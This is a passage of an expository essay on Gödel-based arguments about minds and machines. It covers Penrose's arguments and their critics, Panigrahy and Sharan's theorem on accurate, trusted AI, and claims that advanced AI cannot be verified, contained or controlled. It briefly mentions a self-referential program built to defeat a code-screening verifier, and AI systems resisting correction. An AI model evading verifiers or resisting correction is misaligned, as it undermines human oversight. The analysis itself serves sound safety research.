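He noted that none of the nine commentators had disputed this conclusion. But, as Benacerraf replied to Lucas, mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds this unsurprising, since the algorithm might be as complicated as a brain.

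Penrose argued that if an algorithm produced our mathematical reasoning, we would know that it was sound. If someone showed us the algorithm as a list of axioms and rules, we would see that each axiom was true, because we accept whatever the algorithm accepts, and that each rule was valid, because mathematicians would not rely on a rule they found dubious. Chalmers objects that the algorithm might be nothing like such a list. It could be a program that simulates a whole brain, which considers a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent system of axioms and rules, but the rules may be almost as complex as the program. Mathematicians never consult these rules, so their confidence in their own methods does not help them judge whether the rules are valid.

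A brain scan would not help Penrose's argument either. Suppose neuroscientists discovered from a scan that a certain system F describes our reasoning. Chalmers points out that F together with the scan results is more than F, so the two could establish that F is consistent without contradiction. Gödel's theorem rules out only F proving its own consistency.

One could fill the gap by claiming that people can tell whether any system at all is consistent. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds this implausible even for an idealised mind, and cites similar remarks by the logician Per Lindström. He also cites the logician Peter Koellner's objection, which Krajewski raised against Lucas too, that the claim assumes what it is supposed to prove. For any program P, adding the axiom "P never halts" to Robinson arithmetic gives a system that is consistent exactly when P never halts. If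 P does halt, Robinson arithmetic proves that it does, which contradicts the new axiom. If P never halts, all the axioms are true, so they are consistent. A person who could always judge consistency could therefore solve the halting problem, which no machine can do.

Penrose replied that he considered an unknowably sound algorithm far-fetched, though he had not meant to exclude it by logic alone. The algorithm would have to answer questions that standard set theory cannot, because mathematicians can accept the Gödel sentence of set theory. No such question affected whether our remote ancestors survived. Penrose thinks natural selection more likely favoured a general capacity for understanding. That seems reasonable, but a general capacity might be computational. Penrose needs a further reason to think that understanding is not computational, which his Gödelian argument was meant to provide.

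### Supposing that I am the system

Chalmers thought the second argument was free of these flaws and that most commentators had missed it. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), a survey, also calls it the most sophisticated and promising argument of its kind. In the following version, "I am F" means that F proves exactly the statements I could ever prove mathematically.

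1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On our supposition the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. Since F′ is sound, it is consistent. So its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. By reasoning from the supposition to step 4, I have established the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)".
6. F proves whatever I can establish, so F proves this conditional.
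7. F′ contains F and has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′).
8. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F.
9. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system, so I am not a formal system.

Without the additional axiom, the argument would show only that F proves "if I am F, then G(F)", which is harmless because F need not prove that I am F. Once the supposition is an axiom, the system proves its own Gödel sentence.

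Chalmers first stated the argument with the stronger supposition that I *know* that I am F. That version shows only that I could not know this. Penrose replied that he needs to suppose only that I am F, so he concludes that I am not F, whatever I know or believe about it. Even the weaker conclusion, that I could not know that I am F, would be striking, because Gödel had thought it possible that people might discover by experiment which program matched their mathematical reasoning, and this would rule that out.

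### The certainty that one is sound

Chalmers came to think that step 2 was the weak point. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, another commentator, he adapted a result of Löb's to show that a reasoner that is certain of its own consistency contradicts itself.

Write B(A) for "I believe A", where to believe something is to hold it with the certainty of a proof. Chalmers assumes that the reasoner can do Peano arithmetic and that it meets four conditions:

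1. If the reasoner can assert A, it can assert B(A).
2. It asserts that if B(A) and B(A → C), then B(C).
3. It asserts that if B(A), then B(B(A)).
4. It asserts "not B(0 = 1)". In other words, it is certain that it is consistent.

The first three are the conditions on the provability predicate in the second incompleteness theorem, with belief in place of proof. Gödel's self-reference trick again gives a sentence G for which the reasoner can assert

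G ↔ not B(G).

The contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. The reasoner can assert that G implies "not B(G)". By the first two conditions, it can therefore assert that if B(G), then B(not B(G)).
2. By the third condition, it asserts that if B(G), then B(B(G)).
3. So it can assert that if it believes G, it believes both "B(G)" and "not B(G)". Anything follows from a contradiction, so it can assert that if B(G), then B(0 = 1).
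4. By the fourth condition, it asserts "not B(0 = 1)", so it can assert "not B(G)".
5. That is equivalent to G, so it can assert G, and by the first condition it can assert B(G).
6. It can now assert both "B(G)" and "not B(G)".

None of these steps assumes that the reasoner is a program, so a reasoner whose thinking no computer could reproduce would also contradict itself. A similar contradiction therefore arises without the supposition "I am F", which Penrose had blamed for his. Chalmers gives up the fourth condition instead and concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it unassailably. One could reject a different condition, but Chalmers thinks that the others are straightforward and that Penrose relies on them too.

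The result still allows a mathematician to think it very likely that her methods are consistent because they have worked well so far. But in step 6 Penrose counts what he has inferred from his own soundness among the theorems of F, so he must be able to prove that he is sound, not just think it likely. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes the lack of certainty about one's own soundness as a core objection to both Lucas and Penrose.

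### Penrose's limit on what the reasoner may assert

Penrose found it strange to deny that mathematicians can trust their own proofs, since the point of a proof is to produce belief. In his view, self-trust leads to paradox only when the reasoner may assert anything at all, just as set theory leads to paradox if it allows a set of all sets. He therefore allowed the reasoner to assert only that particular computations never halt. Such claims are finitely refutable, meaning that if one is false, some finite computation shows this.

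He gives the example of a reasoner that asserts every true claim that some computation never halts, and asserts nothing else. It may privately consider anything, including the fact that all its assertions are true. Chalmers's sentence G is not a claim that some computation never halts, so the reasoner never asserts it, and no contradiction arises.

The example is coherent, but as Penrose says, this reasoner is not a computational system. For a program that has its own text, "this program never outputs G" is a claim that a computation never does something. G is then one of the sentences the program may assert, and the contradiction returns. Limiting which sentences may be asserted therefore makes self-trust safe for Penrose's reasoner but not for a program. A mechanist can reply that we are machines and do not have this kind of certainty about ourselves.

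Limiting the principles about proof to arithmetical statements also damages the second argument, because "I am F" compares a formal system with a human being and so is not a statement of arithmetic. Stern points out that two steps then fail. The first is from the soundness of F to the soundness of F′. F′ proves a statement A when F proves "if I am F, then A", and trusting F on arithmetic is no reason to trust it on that conditional. The second is from my having established "if I am F, then G(F′)" to F's proving it. F has to match me only on arithmetical statements, and this conditional is not arithmetical.

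### Feferman's corrections

Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, had already complained that Penrose used "sound" in two senses. In some places he meant that all the finitely refutable claims a system proves are true, and in others that all its arithmetical theorems are. For a system that includes Peano arithmetic, the first sense amounts to consistency. Suppose the system proves "every number has property R", where a computer can check R, but some number lacks R. The system can carry out the check and prove that this number lacks R, so it is inconsistent. Gödel's theorem requires soundness only in the first sense. But Penrose tended to argue for the second, saying that we know a system is sound because we understand what its axioms are about and see that they are true.

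Penrose was also wrong about omega-consistency, the assumption stronger than consistency that Gödel used in his original proof. He wrote that the statement "F is omega-consistent" is finitely refutable, but it has the more complex form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...". He also claimed that if F is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds its Gödel sentence as an axiom. Feferman's counterexample is the consistent system F that consists of Peano arithmetic and the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The Gödel sentence of F is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, which implies that Peano arithmetic, a part of F, is consistent. Adding the sentence to F therefore contradicts the axiom.

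Penrose accepted the corrections and removed omega-consistency from later printings. Feferman didn't think these mistakes were enough to undermine the argument, though he thought that so many of them "should give one pause".

Feferman also doubted the picture of mathematics behind Penrose's argument. A machine that proves theorems by brute force generates one proof after another until one ends with the right statement, and Feferman thought it ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians work like this. They find proofs through insight, trial and experience, for which there are no general rules, and a machine could in principle check a proof only once it is finished. Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he said Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this view.

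He also denied that mathematicians need Penrose's kind of insight into what the axioms are about. They can accept a system's Gödel sentence by reducing the system's consistency to that of another system they have better reasons to trust. For set theory, the insight itself is in doubt. Gödel said in a 1930s lecture that the theory's axioms, read as meaningful statements, presuppose a Platonism "which cannot satisfy any critical mind" and does not even convince people that the axioms are consistent.

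### Truth and knowability

Lindström considered the second argument inconclusive but thought it less clear exactly why. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003), the philosopher Stewart Shapiro argued that it seems to use the notions of truth and knowability without restricting the sentences they apply to, and that without such a restriction, its premises are inconsistent.

Stern shows how this happens. In Penrose's argument "proof" does not mean proof in a particular system. It means any proof that the human mind could produce, which logicians call absolute provability. Stern finds that the argument needs two principles about it:

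- If a statement is absolutely provable, it is true.
- If one has proved a statement, one can also prove that it is absolutely provable.

Penrose uses the first principle to support the claim that F is sound if I am F. The second lets him count his own conditional as absolutely provable, and therefore as a theorem of F.

John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 showed that these two principles are inconsistent in any theory that contains Robinson arithmetic. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "N is not absolutely provable". If N were absolutely provable, it would be true by the first principle, and so it would not be absolutely provable. Therefore N is not absolutely provable. This is equivalent to N, so we have proved N. By the second principle, we can then prove that N is absolutely provable, which is a contradiction. N resembles the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", with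 provability in place of truth.

Gödel knew about paradoxes of this kind. According to Wang, he thought that if someone could resolve them, there would be a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Several logicians have since tried to rebuild Penrose's argument in theories designed to avoid the paradoxes. One standard method divides provability into levels, so that a statement can only be about provability at levels below its own. Stern says this does not help Penrose, because the same problem arises at each level and he can never draw his conclusion. Shapiro judged that the usual restrictions either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or rely on assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

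Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, used a formal theory called DTK, which allows sentences about truth and provability to apply to one another without sorting them into levels. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain how DTK avoids contradiction. It has a predicate D, for "determinate", which excludes paradoxical sentences that are neither true nor false. All arithmetical statements are determinate. One may infer from a proof of a statement that it is true, or that it is humanly knowable, only if the statement is determinate.

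Koellner proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of DTK, a theory that allows the kind of self-reference Penrose needs, but that Penrose's argument is invalid there. He also proved that DTK neither proves nor refutes either half of the disjunction, even with stronger principles about absolute provability. Both mechanism and its denial are therefore consistent with DTK.

Koellner found two illegitimate steps in the argument, where Penrose applies the rules for truth and for knowability to indeterminate sentences. Corradini and Galvan replied in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* that both steps become legitimate if one interprets the sentences as being about arithmetical formulas only, but they agreed that the argument remains partly inconclusive. In a later paper, from 2024, they showed that if some formal system proves exactly the arithmetical statements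 that people can know, then people can also know a determinate non-arithmetical statement that the system does not prove.

They take this to show that mind and machine differ, but not that the mind is superior. The theorem allows that a formal system could prove arithmetical statements no human could ever know, in which case no human could know that the system is consistent. The theorem also concerns an idealised knower who makes no mistakes, so it does not show that an actual person differs from every machine.

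Stern found a consistent theory in which Penrose's general strategy gives a sound argument against mechanism. He does not think the argument should convince anyone, because it depends on what he calls a pathological feature of the theory.

### Errors and stable soundness

All these versions idealise the mathematician. When commentators objected that mathematicians make mistakes, Penrose answered that mathematical errors are correctable. He was interested in what people can perceive in principle by mathematical insight, and he thought they could not strive for such an ideal if they were merely computational. Chalmers did not want to rest his objection to Penrose on human error either. If Penrose's argument failed only because people make mistakes, those mistakes would somehow be essential to our ability to see that Gödel sentences are true, which Chalmers found implausible.

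But allowing a reasoner to correct its statements raises Putnam's objection to Lucas again, that Gödel's theorem may not apply to a reasoner that can always withdraw a statement. *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (Savelyev, 2020) extends the theorem to such reasoners.

Savelyev's reasoner produces a sequence of arithmetical sentences, marking each with a plus if it now asserts the sentence or a minus if it no longer does. A sentence is stable if it is marked plus at some point and never marked minus afterwards. The reasoner is stably sound if all its stable sentences are true, however many false ones it asserts and later withdraws.

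A program can sometimes do more if it is allowed to revise its answers than if every answer must be final. For example, a program can go through all polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, mark each one as having no whole-number solution, and change the mark if it finds one. The equations whose marks never change are exactly those without whole-number solutions. No program can list exactly these equations without ever withdrawing one.

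Savelyev proves that if a program generates such a sequence and is stably sound, one can construct from it a true arithmetical sentence that does not follow from its stable sentences. To sketch the proof, let D be a program that gives changing verdicts on other programs. D settles on a program T if from some point on it always answers plus for T, which is supposed to mean that T does not settle on its own text. Suppose that D is stably sound. If D settled on its own text, its verdict would be true, so D would not settle on its own text, which is a contradiction. Therefore D does not settle on its own text. That is a true statement of the kind D is supposed to recognise, but D never settles on it.

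Savelyev applies the theorem to humanity rather than to an individual, because individuals decline and die. Majority consensus might decide what humanity asserts at each moment. He assumes that humanity stably asserts all the theorems of Robinson arithmetic and that its stable assertions are sound, or at least 1-consistent. A system fails to be 1-consistent if it proves that some number has a certain checkable property but also proves, for each number separately, that the number lacks it. Savelyev concludes that either the human brain has processes that no computer can reproduce, or there is a true arithmetical statement that humanity will never stably decide.

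This is Gödel's disjunction again, for a reasoner that can make mistakes and correct them. It does not refute mechanism, because a mechanist can accept the second alternative. Savelyev assumes stable soundness because human knowledge appears to converge on truth. The record of corrected mistakes gives this some support. But the assumption covers an unlimited future, and one false statement that humanity accepted and never withdrew would make it false.

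Stable soundness would not save Penrose's second argument either, since he would still have to know that he was stably sound. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (Savelyev, 2022) also extends the second incompleteness theorem to systems whose assertions are generated by a program in this revisable way. If such a system includes Peano arithmetic and is 1-consistent, it cannot prove its own 1-consistency.

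## The theorem that a trusted AI system cannot match human reasoning

Lucas and Penrose both had to explain how anyone could know that a reasoner as capable as a human mathematician was sound, and neither succeeded. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California avoid this difficulty by making trust in the system a condition of their theorem. They prove that, under their definitions of the terms, an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once.

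The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and then in the proceedings of a 2026 symposium on responsible computing. The preprint used "safe" where the published version uses "accurate", and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) where it uses "human-level reasoning", so the preprint concluded that "safety, trust and AGI are mutually incompatible". The core proofs stayed almost the same, and the published proof about calibration still contains the phrase "calibration safe". The new wording fits the mathematics better, because the property the proofs use is never making a false claim. A system that answers "don't know" to everything has this property, and a system that has it could still do harm in other ways.

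### Three definitions

An AI system, for Panigrahy and Sharan, takes an instance of some task and either answers it or abstains. The three properties are as follows:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes. If it makes random choices, any answer it has some chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proofs, on tests or on both, and it may be mistaken.
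- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

A system that answers by flipping a coin satisfies the last definition for any yes-or-no task, because it always has some chance of being right. But a system fails the definition if some human can provably solve even one instance that the system never solves. By that standard, no individual mathematician reasons at human level either, because other people have proofs that she would never find.

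### The Gödel program

The main task is program verification. The system, A, reads the text of a program P and either answers whether P halts on every input or answers "don't know". A can be any program, including a language model.

Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that they call the Gödel program. Its input is a pair (P, T), where P is the text of a program and T is supposed to be a trace, or step-by-step record, of A examining P. In outline, it works like this:

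1. Check every step of T. If T is not a genuine record of A examining P, stop.
2. If T does not end with the verdict that P halts on every input, stop. Also stop if P does not accept pairs of this kind as input.
3. Otherwise, run P on the pair (P, T) and return something different from P's output, such as that output plus 1.

The Gödel program checks a finished trace of A's run instead of running A, so it cannot get stuck if A runs forever. This also works for systems that make random choices, because if A has any chance of reaching a verdict, some trace records it doing so.

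The first lemma is that if A is accurate, the Gödel program halts on every input. Steps 1 and 2 only check a finite record. The program reaches step 3 only if A has certified that P halts on every input. If A is accurate, P does halt on every input, so the run of P on (P, T) ends, and so does the Gödel program.

The second lemma is that A never certifies that the Gödel program halts on every input. Suppose A did, and let T be the trace that records the certification. If the Gödel program is given its own text and T as input, both checks succeed, so in step 3 it runs itself on the same input and returns something different from the result. Its output would then differ from itself, which is impossible.

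People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so by the first lemma they can conclude that the Gödel program halts on every input. By the second lemma, A can never reach this conclusion. These people can therefore solve an instance that A cannot, so A does not reason at human level.

The proof of the second lemma has a small gap. Panigrahy and Sharan state the lemma for every system, accurate or not, and derive the contradiction from the fact that a deterministic program has only one output for each input. But on this input the program might have no output, because it would call itself, the second copy would call a third, and so on forever. In that case there is no contradiction, and A's verdict is false. A system that outputs "halts on every input" for every program is a counterexample to the lemma as stated. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that A is accurate, and an accurate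 system cannot give a false verdict.

### Plans, graphs and harmful programs

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider the simpler question of whether a program halts on one particular input. They write a program that calls A to determine whether the current run will halt. If A outputs "does not halt", the program stops; otherwise it loops forever. An accurate A cannot output "does not halt", because the program would then stop. The program therefore never halts, but A cannot output that fact. This run is essentially the computation C(k, k) from Penrose's argument.

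The same example becomes a planning problem if each configuration of the running program is a state, each step is a move and halting is the goal. No sequence of moves reaches the goal. People who trust A have a short proof of this, but A has no answer. A variant of the program halts unless A says that it will halt, which gives a planning problem with a solution. For this variant, Panigrahy and Sharan must also assume that A always finishes.

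Another version sets a time limit of T steps. The program calls A to predict whether the program will halt within T steps, and halts if A answers "no". If A takes t steps to answer "no", and calling A and halting take a fixed number c of further steps, the program halts after t + c steps. When t is less than T − c, this is within the limit, so A is wrong. An accurate A that runs for at most about T − c steps must therefore answer "don't know", while the human proof has a constant length however large T is. Panigrahy and Sharan restate this as a problem about whether a path connects two points in a graph of size T.

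This result is about speed, and every problem in it is decidable. If A takes slightly longer than T steps, it can truthfully answer that the program does not halt within T steps, because T steps have already passed. The difference in speed could still matter in practice, since a short program can describe a graph far too large to search.

The published paper extends the theorem to other properties of behaviour, as Rice's theorem extends the halting result. For example, a program is defined as harmful if it ever enters one of a set of states specified in advance. Suppose a program calls A to check whether the program is harmless. If A answers yes, the program enters a harmful state, and otherwise it does something harmless. An accurate A cannot answer yes, so the program is harmless, but A can never certify it. The argument requires that A always finish and never enter a harmful state itself,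 because any program that calls A also enters the states A enters.

People may not need to trust A to solve this example. If A is deterministic, they can run it once on the program and see that it does not answer "harmless". They then know that the program will take the harmless branch, even if A is wrong about many other programs. This method does not work for the original Gödel program, because whether that program halts on every input depends on A's verdicts about infinitely many programs, and no finite number of runs can check them all.

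### Calibration in place of accuracy

Most systems make mistakes, so Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that are approximately right. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" with a probability p above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same applies to "does not halt".

Their example is a program that makes random choices. It runs A on its own text again and again to estimate whether p, the probability that A says "halts", is above or below one half. If p seems to be above, the program loops forever, and if p seems to be below, it stops. The estimation procedure is right at least 99% of the time unless p is exactly 0.5. There are four cases:

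- If p is above 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01, so p is too high.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the estimation rarely finishes. The program halts with probability at most 0.1, so p is again too high.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts with probability at least 0.99, so p is too low.
- If p is 0, the program halts with probability at least 0.99, and A has broken no rule, because calibration puts no condition on an answer that A never gives.

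A calibrated system that always finishes must therefore never say "halts" about a program that almost certainly halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system always abstains on this program, but their proof doesn't rule out that it says "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, which would stay within the tolerance. The main conclusion still holds, because the system never gives the right answer.

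A more serious problem is that calibration normally describes a long series of forecasts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Panigrahy and Sharan require A to be nearly right about every program. A system calibrated in the usual sense could be badly wrong about this one program and make up for it on others, so the theorem does not apply to it.

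### What the human has proved

The theorem has attracted little published discussion so far. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) cites it and presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeeping AI agents. Nobody seems to have published a critique, so the criticisms in this section are new unless attributed to someone.

The first lemma shows that if A is accurate, the Gödel program halts on every input. To conclude that the program does halt on every input, a person needs to know that A is accurate. In the theorem she only assumes this, and Panigrahy and Sharan allow the assumption to rest on incomplete tests. But a human-level system has to match only provably correct solutions, and her conclusion is not proved because it depends on an unproved assumption.

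If assumptions counted as proofs, the theorem would be trivial. Whenever an accurate system answered "don't know" to a question, anyone who happened to assume the right answer would have a one-line "proof" of it. The system would then fall short of human level, and showing this would not require a Gödel program.

A defender could say that assuming A's accuracy is different, because people who rely on all of A's answers are already committed to its accuracy, and so to a claim that A can never output. That is true, much as someone who accepts Peano arithmetic has reason to accept that it is consistent. But it is weaker than the claim that people can solve a problem A cannot.

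Sometimes people can prove that a system is accurate. Suppose A certifies a program only when Peano arithmetic proves that the program halts on every input. Set theory proves that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, so a mathematician can prove outright that A's Gödel program halts on every input. But a verifier that searches for proofs in set theory can find the same proof. People would have an advantage over every machine only if they could find proofs of accuracy that no machine could find, and Lucas and Penrose did not show that people can do this.

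Whether A counts as human-level also depends on whether anyone trusts it, even though trust does not change its answers. If nobody trusts A, perhaps nobody can prove that its Gödel program halts, and A may count as human-level. Once a single person trusts it, the standard for human-level reasoning rises and A no longer meets it.

### Giving the system the same assumption

Putnam's objection to Lucas applies here too, because a machine can prove the conditional as well as a person can. The proof is short and elementary. The task prevents A from stating the conditional, because it allows A only three possible verdicts about a program, but a theorem prover could state it easily.

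Suppose the designers add the axiom "A is accurate" to A, producing a new system, A′, that can certify A's Gödel program. If A is accurate and A′ reasons correctly, this verdict is true. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that such additions only push the problem one step further, because A′ has a Gödel program of its own. They are right, but people also have to take another step, from trusting A to trusting A′. The same exchange occurs in Lucas's game with the mechanist.

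The designers might instead add the self-referential axiom "this system is accurate". The system could then apply the first lemma to itself and certify its own Gödel program. By the second lemma, an accurate system never does this, so adding the axiom would make it false. Chalmers found much the same problem for any reasoner that is certain of its own consistency, whether or not it is a machine.

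### A Gödel program for a person

Suppose a computer program could reproduce the verdicts of Alice, a mathematician who judges whether programs halt. One could then write a Gödel program for her. If she is accurate, it halts on every input, but she can never give that verdict. Her colleague Bob can give it if he trusts her, and so can an AI system that has her accuracy as an axiom. The theorem's reasoning therefore implies that an accurate and trusted human cannot match an AI system. Whiteley made a similar point against Lucas with a sentence that anyone except Lucas could consistently assert.

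The reply that no program could reproduce Alice's verdicts assumes that mechanism is false. Another possible reply is that Alice, like everyone, sometimes makes mistakes, so she is not accurate in the required sense. But then the theorem compares people who are allowed to make mistakes with an AI system that is not allowed to, and it does not apply to an AI system that makes mistakes as people do.

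Panigrahy and Sharan's claim covers only AI systems that are accurate and trusted. They do not claim that human reasoning is superior, and they point out that people have limited resources and make errors. They also distinguish their aim from that of Lucas and Penrose, who wanted to separate human reasoning from every machine. Lucas needed someone to vouch for the machine's consistency, whereas the theorem's conditions guarantee it. This makes their argument more rigorous than his, but it also means that the theorem is not evidence against mechanism, because a second program that assumed the AI system's accuracy could replace the human in the proof without invalidating it.

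### How much one instance matters

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their examples are worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they point out that Gödel's and Turing's theorems are also about worst cases, and argue that knowing the limits is still important. They add, more speculatively, that programs which call an AI system may not be implausible once AI systems have general-purpose abilities.

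The first reply justifies proving the theorem, but it does not justify reading "not human-level" in its everyday sense. Panigrahy and Sharan compare their examples to chess positions that most players can solve easily and a supposedly human-level system cannot. Failing on such positions would suggest the system understands chess less well than people do. A Gödel program differs because its author builds it from the system being tested, and every accurate system has one, however capable.

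As for the second reply, a program that calls A causes trouble only if it runs A on itself and then does the opposite of what A's output predicts. Someone might write such a program to defeat a verifier that screens code for harmful behaviour. An accurate verifier will not certify the program, even though it is harmless. Anyone who wants what the program does can submit its harmless part without the call to A, and A may well be able to certify that part.

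Panigrahy and Sharan also say that looser versions of the three properties might be compatible and still useful in practice. Trust is one property that could be loosened. Someone who is 99.9% sure that A is accurate should be at least 99.9% sure that its Gödel program halts on every input. But she has no proof that it does, so A can fail to match her conclusion and still meet the definition of human-level reasoning.

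## From no general test for safety to no proof that this system is safe

Panigrahy and Sharan built one special program that a given AI system could not certify. Other writers have concluded more broadly from the same mathematics that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe. Most of them start from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. An earlier result about prediction does not start from that fact, and it applies to each powerful program separately.

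### Predictors too powerful to analyse

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studied programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Legg asked what it takes to learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

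No predictor learns every sequence that a program can generate. For any predictor p, one can write a program that endlessly runs p and outputs the opposite of its prediction. That program is only slightly longer than p, so p fails on a sequence about as complex as itself. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have complexity of roughly n or more.

Such predictors exist for every n. One stores the number h of programs of length up to n that produce symbols forever. It runs all programs up to that length in parallel until h of them have produced enough symbols, then copies the next symbol from one that agrees with the sequence so far.

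The theorem about incompleteness is that for any consistent formal system F that can express these claims, there is a number m with the following property. If n is greater than m, F does not prove of any predictor that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The proof resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of incompleteness:

1. Write a program that lists the proofs in F until it finds one showing that some predictor p learns all these sequences. The program then outputs p.
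2. The program consists of a description of F, a routine for listing proofs, and the number n. Only the last of these depends on n, and it takes about log n binary digits to write down.
3. If the program finds a proof, the p that it outputs has a complexity of at most about log n plus a constant.
4. A predictor that learns all these sequences has a complexity of roughly n, which is far more when n is large. So F contains no such proof.

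Step 4 assumes that what F proves about p is true. If F can carry out the argument about p's opposite, it is enough to assume that F is consistent, because F would then refute its own theorem about p.

Legg estimated that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of F. He concluded that incompleteness limits the mathematical analysis of intelligent systems in general, and that nobody can discover extremely powerful learning algorithms by mathematics alone.

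The theorem covers every sufficiently powerful predictor, however carefully its designers wrote it. But it only rules out a proof in F that the predictor is powerful. F may still prove other things about the predictor, for example that it never outputs anything except 0 or 1. A stronger system can prove that some predictors are powerful where F cannot, though it has its own limit m.

Another result in the paper makes the theorem less relevant in practice. Legg describes one short predictor and proves that it learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can compute in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. This predictor is much too slow to use, but its existence shows that only sequences nobody could compute in practice require a complex predictor. Incompleteness arises only because the predictor has to learn those sequences too.

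At about this time, Legg also thought he had a sketch of a proof that Friendly AI is unprovable. The blog Nintil mentioned the sketch ten years later and said it "wasn't solid". According to a reader's comment below the post, the argument was that a proof that an AI is powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, which is impossible for Gödelian reasons. The reader answered that one could assume the AI is powerful and prove only "if this AI is powerful, it is safe". This conditional does not imply that the AI is powerful, so Legg's theorem does not rule out a proof of it. Many safety claims don't mention power.

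### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues asked whether a program could examine any AI program before it runs and say whether it would harm people. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, gives an account of their proof. Suppose there is a procedure Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly says whether program R would cause harm when given D, a description of the state of the world. Suppose too that at least one harmful action, HarmHumans(), takes a finite time to carry out. The reduction then goes as follows:

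1. Take any program T and any input I, and ask whether T halts on I.
2. Write a program R that simulates T on I in isolation, so that T itself cannot affect anything. If the simulation ends, R calls HarmHumans().
3. R causes harm if T halts on I, and causes no harm if T runs forever.
4. The answer that Harm gives about R therefore settles whether T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No such procedure exists.

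The proof is correct, and the same construction shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will output "launch". A perfect containment procedure would run harmless programs and block harmful ones, so it would have to solve the same problem.

The title claims more than this. A procedure that blocks every program contains any superintelligence but makes it useless. A procedure that runs a program only after checking a proof that it is harmless also contains every harmful program, as long as the proofs are sound. The theorem rules out a procedure that always finishes, blocks everything harmful and allows everything harmless. Haider infers from this that containment will have to allow a small error rate. But designers can choose a procedure that errs only by blocking harmless programs, so that nothing harmful gets through.

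### Claims that nobody can control advanced AI

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more generally that the control problem has no solution and that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. He observes that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem is solvable in principle, although computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in it. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that partial safety is not good enough when human survival is at stake.

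He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy accepts that some programs are provably safe, such as an unchanging tic-tac-toe program that people can verify from its source code. So whatever makes advanced systems different must be something more than being programs, such as their generality, size or ability to change.

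One of Yampolskiy's arguments against complete control is about the order "Disobey this order", which an AI obeys if and only if it disobeys it. Haider compares such orders to Gödel's unprovable statements, but they are more like the liar sentence. A Gödel sentence is not contradictory, and it is true if its system is consistent. Nobody can carry out Yampolskiy's order, however obedient they are, so an AI's failure to do so is no evidence that it is out of control. The order does show that "do whatever you are told" is not a coherent specification. Yampolskiy himself considers literal obedience undesirable, partly because orders can conflict or be paradoxical.

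Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 results and note how well each is established. They record the proof that AI is uncontrollable as holding "under degenerate conditions". They place the theorems of Gödel, Turing, Rice and Löb in a category of limits on deduction, separate from categories such as limits on learning from data and limits on computing power. They conclude that the limits on deduction rule out a 100% guarantee of security. This is correct if the guarantee has to come from one method that works for every system, but these theorems alone do not rule out a proof that one particular system is secure under stated assumptions. They also warn that some of the results they cover are too specific, or depend on hidden assumptions that limit their use.

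Haider names five obstacles to complete control. Two of them don't involve incompleteness: nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, and a system that pursues a goal may resist correction. Haider defines complete control as fully predicting what an AI will do and ensuring that it meets its safety requirements in every scenario. But a system can be guaranteed to meet its safety requirements without being fully predictable. For example, a programmer can prove that a strong chess program never makes an illegal move, even though nobody can predict every move it will make.

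Haider quotes Gerwin Klein, a specialist in software verification, as saying of a system with truly unexpected behaviour that "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". This is true if "truly unexpected" means that nothing about the behaviour is fixed in advance. But behaviour can be unexpected and still follow fixed rules, as when a chess program surprises its opponent with a legal move.

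### Fixed systems, finite systems and systems that change

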